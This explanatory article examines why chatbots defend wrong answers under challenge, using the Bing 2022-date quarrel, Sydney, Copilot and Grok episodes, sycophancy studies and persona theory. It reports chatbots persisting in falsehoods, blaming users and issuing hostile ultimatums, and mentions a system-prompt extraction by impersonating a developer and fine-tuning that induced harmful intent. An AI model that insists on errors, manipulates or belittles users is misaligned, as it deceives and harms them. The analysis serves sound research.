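# Why language models double down when challenged: imitation of human arguments as a source of overconfidence

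## What does it mean for a language model to double down?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes defend a wrong answer after a user tells them it is wrong. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the sociologist Healy (2025) asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". It answered three, and when Healy objected, it explained why three was correct, using confident words such as "Yep" and "Nope".

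Not every model made this mistake, and GPT-5 did not make it every time. One of Healy's students got the right count. The blogger minimaxir (2025) asked a range of models from that summer the same question 274 times each. The chat version of GPT-5 often failed, sometimes correcting itself halfway through a reply, while most of the others answered correctly every time. The exchange is therefore only an illustration and does not show how often such things happen.

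### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given "The cat sat on the", a model might put most of the probability on "mat", a little on "sofa" and almost none on "democracy". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the same calculation on the longer text. A full reply takes hundreds of these steps.

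The model gets its probabilities from training, which has several stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, it predicts the next token at every point in a huge collection of mostly human writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. For example, web pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, according to Barolo. Predicting such text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a discussion on a web forum, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions.

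Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common on the web. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the early remedy, which was to format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant so that the base model would continue the assistant's part and answer the question.

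Post-training, the later training that shapes the model into an assistant, makes that part permanent. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict good replies in example conversations written by people. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score answers roughly as those people would, and training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. OpenAI used both steps in early 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with 40 contractors ranking the answers. Because RLHF reinforces whatever the raters like, it can reinforce a false answer if they like it.

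In 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming puzzles, became another standard stage of training. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this the "de facto new major stage" and said it used up computing power that the laboratories had intended for pretraining (quoted in Willison, 2025).

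Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in "mid-training" (the same prediction task on more specialised text) and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than one per cent of the total. This is a reason to look for the origin of argumentative replies in pretraining, but a weak one, because a little training can change behaviour a lot. Comparing copies of one model from different stages is a better method, but few developers publish them all. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release that includes a copy from every major stage.

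A chatbot's model receives more than the user's latest message. Its input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. ChatGPT's first one began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI". The whole conversation so far comes next, including the model's own replies, and the model processes all of it again before each new reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for software developers, explains that they must send the full history with every request. (An option still in testing stores the history on Anthropic's side instead.) Developers may also insert replies that the model never wrote, so an experimenter can plant a wrong answer and see whether the model defends it. In Healy's chat, when GPT-5 responded to the first objection, its input already contained its own claim that there were three b's.

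### Keeping the answer, sounding certain, getting heated

A language model doubles down when it keeps a wrong answer after a challenge and defends it, often with more stated certainty than before. In everyday use, the phrase also suggests a heated tone. But whether a model keeps its answer, how certain it sounds and how heated it becomes can vary independently.

A model can keep its answer while sounding uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged several small open models by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. Someone who judged by the opening words would have thought that it usually changed its answer.

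Models that sound certain without sticking to their answers are just as familiar. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions the chatbot that replies "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then makes another error. If it states the new error as firmly as the old one, it has changed its answer without becoming less confident.

Google's Gemma models can express strong emotion without doubling down. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles that have no solution and rejected every attempt. Over eight turns, the largest Gemma model they tested expressed a high level of distress in more than 70% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. One reply, "I give up and cannot find the right arrangement," expresses despair at the model's own failure and doesn't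 defend an answer.

A model can persist even while flattering the user. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports a study in which 72 consultants questioned business advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The more they pushed, the harder it defended its recommendation, while its language became apologetic and complimentary. In the blueberry exchange, GPT-5 was persistent and certain but not unpleasant. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was all three when it insisted in February 2023 that the year was 2022. An explanation of why models become unpleasant may therefore not explain why they persist.

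Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or as a percentage. It is distinct from the probability the model assigns to its answer, which researchers can read from the calculation that produced the text. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. A model that gets only 60% of such answers right is overconfident. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

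Whether a model seems to have become more confident can depend on the measure used. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several measures over the same conversations with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy held steady or rose. On the same turns, the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer often went up.

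### The four outcomes of a challenge

A challenged answer can be right or wrong, and the model can keep it or drop it. The last column of the table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They are calculated from the rates Lee reports for 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with replies limited to 1,024 tokens.

| First answer | After the challenge | What it amounts to | Questions out of 1,000 (Lee) |
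|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Justified firmness | 570 |
| Right | Dropped | Sycophancy, if the model merely gave way | 90 |
| Wrong | Kept | Persistence in error; doubling down, if the model also defends it | 193 (includes changes to another wrong answer) |
| Wrong | Dropped | Correction, if the new answer is right | 147 (changes to the right answer only) |

Sycophancy means agreeing with or giving in to the user when the evidence doesn't support it. The usual sign is that a model abandons a correct answer, though it can also do this because it rechecked the answer and made a mistake.

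A count of changed answers includes both sycophancy and correction, so it can be very misleading, as Lee's experiment shows. When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, it changed about 55 right answers to wrong ones and about 42 wrong answers to right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it changed 90 right answers to wrong ones and 147 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the short replies, a loss within statistical noise, and rose by 5.7 points with the long ones. A simple count would instead suggest that longer replies made the model much more sycophantic, because changes between right and wrong rose from 97 to 237.

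Lee gives a formula showing that whether a challenge raises a model's accuracy depends partly on how accurate its first answers were. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of those right answers that the model drops when challenged, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is about 76%, and the model started at 66%, so its accuracy rose. A model with the same *k* and *c* that started at 90% would lose about 8 points, because it would have few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to drop.

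Tests that use only right answers have the opposite limitation. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to a structural mechanics problem, along with a question in which the student insisted that the solution was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon upheld the correct work in 98.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 76.0%. These are good scores for resisting pressure, but a program that approved everything would score 100% on this part, so they don't show what the models do when the mistake is their own.

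Researchers disagree most about how to classify cases in which a model abandons a wrong answer. Lee counts a change from wrong to right as a success. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) classes abandoning a wrong answer under pressure as a double failure, because the model neither knew the right answer nor held firm. The two views are compatible if we consider separately which answer the model ended up with and what made it change. *Generative AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT was asked repeatedly whether a simple argument was sound. Without any new relevant information, it went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, so at least one of those changes must have been for the worse.

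A model should change its answer in response to evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) bases its definitions on this principle. A user's insistence does not change which response is correct, but new information in the conversation can. The paper therefore defines sycophancy as adopting the user's answer when it is wrong, and stubbornness as keeping the model's original answer despite the information supplied against it. If a model has counted the letters in a word such as "blueberry", a bare "Are you sure?" gives it no new evidence about the word, but is a fair reason to count again.

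### Error or lie

A model can double down without lying. To lie is to assert something while internally representing it as false, and "doubling down" describes only behaviour. GPT-5 may have had no better count available than three, in which case it persisted in an error but did not lie.

A model's outward behaviour cannot show whether it is lying when it doubles down, and the internal evidence is hard to interpret. Tran cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a model could encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. This makes lying possible in principle but does not demonstrate it, because a network can contain information that plays no part in its reply. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Tran trained a probe to tell right first answers from wrong ones, then applied it throughout the conversation.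 On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose when the model stayed with a wrong one. The probe had looked like a truth detector, but it was following whichever answer the model settled on. This pattern did not hold reliably on most of the other models.

### The imitation explanation

One proposed cause of doubling down is imitation of human arguments. Pretraining text contains many arguments in which a person who is contradicted argues back, becoming more certain and less polite. A model trained to predict such text tends to respond the same way when a user contradicts it, unless later training has made a different reply more probable.

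## What happened when Bing's chatbot insisted that it was 2022?

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing and opened it to people on a waiting list. The chatbot could search the web and ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public a month later. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it scolded them, threatened them or declared its love. In one, a user asked about cinema listings, and the chatbot eventually demanded an apology. Such conversations led researchers to suggest publicly that chatbots argue because they imitate people arguing online.

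### From a film listing to an ultimatum

On 12 February 2023, the Reddit user Curious_Evolver asked Bing's chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. The film had been out since 16 December 2022. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the highlights of the conversation. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes one early reply that Willison left out.

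Bing first said that the film would be released on 16 December 2022 and was therefore not showing yet. Asked for the date, Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023. In its third reply, it calmly but wrongly said that 12 February 2023 "is before December 16, 2022".

The user objected that 2022 could not be in the future if the year was 2023. Bing began its fourth reply with "You are right" and apologised for a mistake, but it retracted the correct date. It now gave the date as 12 February 2022, which put the film's release ten months away. Bing could also have removed the contradiction by giving up its claim that the film was not yet out, but it never changed that claim, and its answer about the year stayed wrong.

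Bing then expressed more confidence. When the user repeated that it was 2023, Bing suggested in its fifth reply that they were confused and added, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." The user's phone, the only new evidence in the conversation, also showed 2023, so Bing suggested in its sixth reply that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. In its seventh reply, Bing said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022 and cited the web, the news and the calendar as its sources.

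Bing's tone changed in its eighth reply. Its earlier replies had been condescending but polite, and about the date, but from this point on they were mostly about the user. The user had written "you are wrong trust me on this one", and Bing answered, "You are the one who is wrong," and then "You are wasting my time and yours." When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, Bing replied that it sounded "assertive" and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". When the user offered to explain, it refused, writing "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing." When the user said that they had meant well, Bing accused them of trying to deceive it.

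Finally, the user asked how to help Bing believe them. Bing said they could admit the error and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Otherwise, it would end the conversation itself. Two buttons appeared below the reply, and one read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior". Bing normally showed buttons like these after every reply to suggest the user's next message.

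The chatbot's first error probably came from outdated knowledge, not from imitating arguments. According to instructions that users extracted from the chatbot, its built-in knowledge ended in 2021, and text from that time treats December 2022 as the future. Google's Gemini 3 got into a similar dispute about the date in 2025. Imitation might explain how the conversation went after the user objected.

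### Why people believed the screenshots

The evidence for this exchange is a set of screenshots, which Willison first thought looked like a prank. He decided they were probably real because they resembled other users' conversations with Bing, and because Curious_Evolver's earlier comments looked like those of an ordinary Reddit user. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had also encountered the chatbot's "combative personality". Pringle showed the replies to a Microsoft spokesperson, who did not dispute them and said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

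When another user gave Bing a link to Willison's article, it replied that the article was "a fictional story" and that Willison had made up the conversation. This was a second confident false denial, and it is not evidence that the conversation was faked, because the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

The screenshots and Microsoft's later statements make it very likely that Bing produced replies of this kind, but they can't show how often, because people tend to share the conversations that go wrong. Microsoft reported that 71% of the feedback on the AI-written answers in the first week was a thumbs up.

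### A complaint from November 2022

Bing's chatbot behaved this way before its public launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude Bing chatbot called Sydney, the product's internal codename. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes one of its replies: "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy of the complaint remains.

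In *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, Mollman (2023) reports that the user, Deepa Gupta, wrote that Sydney became rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. Gupta warned that he might report the chatbot, which called this "a useless action" and told him that nobody would listen to him or believe him. When he mentioned sharing screenshots, it called him "either delusional or paranoid". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did not comment on them, but it confirmed that Sydney was a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had been testing in India since late 2020.

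If the complaint is genuine, Bing did not get its manner simply from the publicity of February 2023 or from text about ChatGPT. It is less clear which model Gupta was talking to. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI had shared its next GPT model with the company in the summer of 2022, so by November the chatbot could have been running on either the old technology or the new.

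Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Microsoft business unit that included Bing, later said the problem went back further. In Latent Space's 2026 interview *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, he recalled that the first version of Sydney in India used Turing Megatron, a model Microsoft had built with Nvidia. Some users thought a person must be writing the replies, and some complained that the chatbot was gaslighting them. If two separately trained models both argued with users, the cause is probably something they had in common, possibly the human text in pretraining or Microsoft's own instructions and example dialogues.

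### What people thought had gone wrong

In February 2023, Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the news agency AFP that he thought the chatbot was mimicking online conversations. He thought that once a conversation turned angry, it would probably stay angry. Laurent Daudet, a co-founder of the French AI company LightOn, suggested to AFP that the model had learned from exchanges that became aggressive or inconsistent. Both were reasoning from how language models work in general, not from knowledge of Bing's training data.

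The Avatar exchange fits Neubig's description quite well. After the eighth reply, the user stopped contradicting Bing and asked how to help, but the replies stayed hostile. However, a single conversation that fits a theory is weak support for it, especially one that people shared because it was so striking.

Microsoft offered two causes in *The new Bing & Edge*, its blog post about the first week. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

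Neither cause fits the Avatar exchange very closely. The user was blunt but never insulting in the published excerpts, so Bing's tone went well beyond anything it could have reflected. The reprimand came at about the user's ninth message, not the 15th, though Willison printed only highlights and the real number may be higher.

Parakhin gave a more detailed account on Twitter. He said that the model's input contains tags marking who wrote what, and that the model lost track of this in long conversations. It was then "just continuing the pattern: someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". This is close to Neubig's explanation, with a technical fault added. It could also explain why Bing repeated the user's own words in its eighth reply, which contains the sentence "Trust me on this one", but people in arguments do that too, so the repetition is weak evidence. In March, Microsoft changed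 the tagging to help the model distinguish the user's text, the search results and its own replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*.

Willison asked instead why Bing behaved this way when ChatGPT, which had been public since the end of November, did not. He started from the chatbot's instructions, which Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had extracted by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI and asking the chatbot to print them. Other people got nearly the same text by other methods. It was a long list of rules for Sydney, including one that its responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on a system prompt to describe the behaviour it wanted.

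A few days later, Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* passed on a similar theory from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen speculated that OpenAI had licensed an advanced model to Microsoft without sharing its valuable data from human raters, and that Microsoft had then hurried to launch before Google.

The long prompt is not strong evidence for this, because a company can also give a long system prompt to a model trained with RLHF. The extracted text may have been incomplete. Parakhin said on Twitter that the real prompt would have contained example dialogues, which the published versions lacked. The contrast with ChatGPT is better evidence, but the two products differed in other ways, including the underlying model and the web search.

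Neubig's theory, Willison's theory and Microsoft's two causes could all be true, because they explain different things. Neubig's theory is about where a model could have learned to argue, and Willison's is about why later training had not made other replies more probable. Microsoft's causes are about what sets off the behaviour in a particular conversation.

Bing might have been imitating science fiction as well as human arguments. In another conversation, when told that it could not remember past sessions, it responded with a long lament that included the question "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison attributed this to science fiction in the training text. Whether a chatbot continues a story about a troubled machine or a forum quarrel, it is playing a character learned from text. Researchers have since developed this idea in more detail.

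### What Microsoft and OpenAI have said about the training

The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) wrongly took the error about the film as a sign that Bing used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document from April, confirmed that the model was GPT-4 and that its staff had begun testing it in late summer 2022. According to the document, Microsoft tried to prevent harmful replies with classifiers, which are separate programs that flag bad content, and a "metaprompt", its term for the system prompt. Both work from outside the model, and the document does not make clear what training the model itself had received by February.

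Some evidence supports the view that the model had not received enough training. In June 2023, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year not to rush the model into Bing without further training. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety at the time, told The Atlantic that GPT-4 in its early form "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror". OpenAI later used ratings from hundreds of testers to reduce some of the model's bad behaviour. Willner's remark is consistent with what Microsoft had written about tone, and suggests that a version with less of this training would reflect its users more.

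Even if Bing's chatbot had too little RLHF, it may have had some. A December 2023 article in The New Yorker, which drew on interviews at Microsoft, describes hundreds of workers comparing answers from the company's version of GPT-4 and identifies the method as RLHF, but doesn't specify whether they did this before or after the February launch. Parakhin wrote at the start of March that Bing's new settings used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so at least one version had been through RLHF within about three weeks of the Avatar exchange. This doesn't establish whether the version Curious_Evolver used had been through it too.

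In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, Parakhin said that Sydney's character was deliberate and that his team had worked hard on "personality shaping". He had learned the value of this while working on Alice, a digital assistant, at the Russian company Yandex. The team wanted a chatbot that was polite but "a little bit on edge", because that "draws people in".

This weakens Bing as evidence for the imitation explanation. If its designers wanted an edgy character, some of the sharpness came from them and not from arguments in the pretraining text. They presumably did not want it to get the year wrong and demand an apology, and in 2023 Microsoft called the tone unintended. Perhaps they asked for a slightly edgy character, and the rest of the behaviour came from what the model had learned about edgy people. Parakhin did not say whether the designers shaped the character with prompts, example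 dialogues or reinforcement learning. This matters because a prompt selects among behaviours the model has already learned, whereas further training can also add new ones.

Outside researchers still don't know whether the February model had any RLHF, which dialogues Microsoft trained it on, or what its full prompt contained. Microsoft has not released copies of the model from different stages of training, so researchers cannot separate the effects of these factors.

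### Shorter conversations

On 17 February, five days after the Avatar exchange, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day without waiting for an explanation. A turn was one message from the user and one reply. In its second *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft justified the limits by saying that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. When a session reached the limit, the user had to clear the conversation and start again.

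Microsoft soon began to relax the limits. On 21 February it allowed 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to a company post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Neowin (2023) reported an increase to 10 and 120 on 8 March, which Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi announced. The limits reached 30 and 300 around the end of May, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Increased Limits, Added More Travel Visuals* (2023).

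Bing also started to end conversations itself, with the words "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that even "How are you?" triggered this message.

Microsoft's other early remedy was to let users choose the chatbot's tone. Its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, announced a test of three settings: Precise for short answers focused on search, Creative for longer and chattier ones, and Balanced in between. The settings were in place by early March, when Microsoft also reported fixing some behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

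The limits on length work because they restrict how much earlier conversation the model receives before each reply. According to the April document, Bing's input included the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. By the eighth reply to Curious_Evolver, this input contained a long argument in which Bing had already insisted several times that it was 2022, so more arguing was a likely continuation. Clearing the conversation leaves the model and its learned tendencies unchanged, but removes the argument it was likely to continue.

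Willison suggested that short chats might also help because a model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, and in a long conversation Microsoft's instructions might have dropped out of the input. But the April document says that Bing sends the metaprompt with every message, which counts against this explanation, at least for the version the document describes.

A limit of 5 turns would have stopped the Avatar exchange around when Bing changed the year to 2022. The user would have avoided the claim about a virus, the reprimand and the ultimatum, but would still have left with the wrong date and the belief that the film was not out. The 30-turn limit in place by June would have allowed the whole published exchange in one session. Ending a conversation early also stops the quarrel without correcting the error.

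The choice of tone was a different kind of remedy because, according to Parakhin, the settings switched between differently trained models as well as different prompts. A user who moved from Creative to Precise may therefore have been talking to a different model.

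## How can learning to predict human text produce a chatbot that argues?

Neubig's theory that Bing's chatbot was mimicking online conversations doesn't fully explain why it argued. Microsoft wanted a search assistant, and the underlying model only assigns probabilities to the next token. For the theory to work, learning to predict text must also teach a model about the people who write it, and something in the chat must then make a quarrelsome person the likely speaker.

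### Why predicting a thread means guessing who is writing

Suppose someone on a forum claims that a film has not come out yet, and someone else replies that it came out in December. The first writer's next post could plausibly be "Oh, you're right, thanks", "Do you have a link?" or "Learn to read a calendar". Knowing whether their earlier post was courteous, or was in capitals and insulted somebody, helps predict which it will be far more than grammar or knowledge of films does.

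In pretraining, a model that ignored the writer's manner would have to spread its probability over all three replies in every such thread, while a model that used it could put most of the probability on one reply and usually be right. The model learns to tell patient writers from touchy ones without any labels, because doing so improves its predictions.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, others believed a different set, and a third group believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements by a single writer, without identifying the writer's group. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and then used it to generate new ones.

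The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the network's articles mostly kept to one point of view. About a third of them fitted the first kind of author, about a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third, which matches the mix in the training data. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

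Real writers do more than list statements, so Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting the unit's value high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

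Another of Andreas's examples suggests why a false claim tends to be followed by a defence of it. Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but if a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction has to match what a believer would write next. In the same way, once GPT-5 had written that "blueberry" contains three b's, the most coherent continuation was what someone who had counted three would write. Asked to justify the count, that person would explain where the third b was.

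### A formula for a mixture of speakers

The idea fits in one line:

P(next text | conversation) = Σₛ P(s | conversation) × P(next text | s, conversation)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability a language model assigns to some next piece of text, given everything so far. On the right, *s* stands for a kind of speaker, and Σ means that we add up the results for all the kinds. The first factor, P(s | conversation), is the probability that the next speaker is of kind *s*, judging by the conversation. The second is the probability that a speaker of this kind would write this text at this point.

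After each reply, the first factor changes according to Bayes' rule. The new probability of a speaker is proportional to the old probability times the probability that this speaker would write that reply. A reply that is more typical of one kind of speaker than another therefore shifts the odds towards the first kind.

For human-written text, the formula follows from the rules of probability whichever kinds of speaker one chooses, so it can't be evidence for anything by itself. The claim about language models is that a fairly small number of familiar character types accounts for much of their behaviour, and that their internal activity tracks something like the first factor.

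### How two denials can change the speaker

Suppose a chatbot's replies could come from a patient helper or a defensive arguer, and at the start the helper is nine times as likely to be the speaker. A user tells the chatbot that it is wrong, and it can either concede or deny the mistake. The helper denies it 20% of the time and the arguer 80%, so the arguer is four times as likely to deny it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real model.

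| Denials so far | Odds, helper to arguer | Probability of the arguer | Chance that the next reply is a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 1 | 9 to 4 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 2 | 9 to 16 | 0.64 | 58% |
| 3 | 9 to 64 | 0.88 | 73% |

Each denial quadruples the arguer's side of the odds. The arguer's probability is 16/(9 + 16), or 0.64, after two denials and 64/(9 + 64), or about 0.88, after three. Another denial becomes more likely only because the speaker is more likely to be the arguer; the helper still denies 20% of the time and the arguer 80%.

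This makes long quarrels more common. If every reply had the same 26% chance of being a denial as the first, fewer than 2% of conversations would have three denials in a row. In the example, about 6% do.

A concession has the opposite effect. It is four times as likely to come from the helper, so one concession cancels one denial. The first few replies can therefore matter a lot, and they are partly random, so two users who raise the same objection could end up in very different conversations.

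If the starting odds favor the helper by 99 to 1, the arguer becomes the more likely speaker after four denials instead of two, and at 999 to 1 it takes five. Post-training that made the helper much more probable at the start would not remove the arguer from the model, but most users would never encounter it.

The example can also explain rising confidence. Arguers use phrases like Bing's "very confident", so these phrases become more probable as an arguer becomes more likely to be the writer. The model's stated confidence can then increase without new evidence for its answer, even while the user gives evidence against it.

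### The model's own replies as evidence

In the example, the evidence about the speaker comes from replies that the model itself generated. In pretraining, the model processes only existing text, where a writer's earlier posts are evidence of what the writer is like. In a chat, it processes the earlier replies under the assistant's name in the same way, even though they came from its own random picks. By contrast, a person who snaps at someone after a bad night's sleep doesn't conclude that they must be aggressive. As Andreas points out, a model begins without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and each token it generates adds information about who is speaking.

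Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot's character to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. They say the chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start, so the range of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. They think a conversation similarly narrows down the characters a chatbot could be playing, without one having been fixed in advance.

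A chatbot that can write hidden notes is an exception, as the paper mentions in a footnote, because it could record an object in those notes and stick to it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the comparison fits them less well, though that reasoning is also text that the model generates and then continues.

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok may have gone through this publicly in July 2025. According to Understanding AI, its account on X at first praised Hitler when users baited it and condemned him when they followed up. Later that day, a post in which it named itself "MechaHitler" drew wide attention. Grok could see posts on X as they appeared, and it started using the name in other conversations. The version on xAI's own website had no such feed and did not change. This suggests that Grok's own posts influenced its behavior, but they were not the only cause, because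 xAI had also added instructions to the X version, including one about not being afraid to offend.

The user's words are also evidence about what kind of speaker is replying. In February 2024, users shared a message that addressed Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, as "SupremacyAGI" and complained about having to worship it. Copilot played the role and threatened users who pushed back. A single message had made a tyrannical machine the likely speaker, and tyrants in stories usually threaten people who defy them.

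### From simulators to the persona selection model

The basic idea predates Bing's quarrel about the date. *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics and the characters it produces to things that move according to those laws. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. Andreas's paper followed in December with a more formal version of the idea and the encyclopedia experiment.

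Janus points out that pretraining rewards a model for producing realistic text, whether or not it is correct. People are often confidently wrong, so a model that predicts them accurately will produce confident falsehoods. Janus also points out that a model can produce a character who wants something without wanting it itself. Pretraining never scores a model on the consequences of its text, so it gives the model no reason to care about winning an argument. Any desire to win in Bing's conversation would therefore belong to the character.

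Early evidence for the first point comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. Andreas reports that a model of that time answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained the answers, so the same model was more or less truthful depending on who seemed to be speaking.

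Shanahan and his co-authors, writing three months after the launch of Bing's chatbot, used it as an example. A chatbot's instructions describe its character only briefly, and the conversation can extend or overwrite that description as it grows. The chatbot can draw on a huge number of characters from its training text. Many love triangles appear in that text, for instance, so a chatbot can start to play a rejected lover.

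Shanahan and colleagues also discuss an error very like the one that started the quarrel. In their example, a chatbot's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it can't look anything up. When asked who the champions are, it answers France, as a knowledgeable person would have done after the 2018 tournament. They suggest telling such an error from an invention by regenerating the answer many times, because an outdated fact will stay much the same while an invented one will vary. Bing's case was less simple, because it could search the web and had already given the correct date.

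These three works are mainly about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues call the effect of later training on their picture "unclear". Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to fill this gap in February 2026 with the persona selection model. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to continue text as many kinds of speaker or character, called personas, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They say the idea is not new and cite all three earlier works.

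In terms of the formula, post-training changes which speaker is likely before the user has written anything, and it also fills in what that speaker is like. A reply that developers reward is evidence about the Assistant, so the effect of training on it depends on what sort of character would have written it. On this account, if developers rewarded a model for defending its correct answers with contempt, the model would become more contemptuous in general, including when it is wrong.

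### What supports the persona account

Some of the best evidence comes from training that changed a model's behavior more broadly than intended. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that a person who slips security holes into someone's program may be malicious, and malicious people do other harmful things. The effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because complying is then no sign of malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

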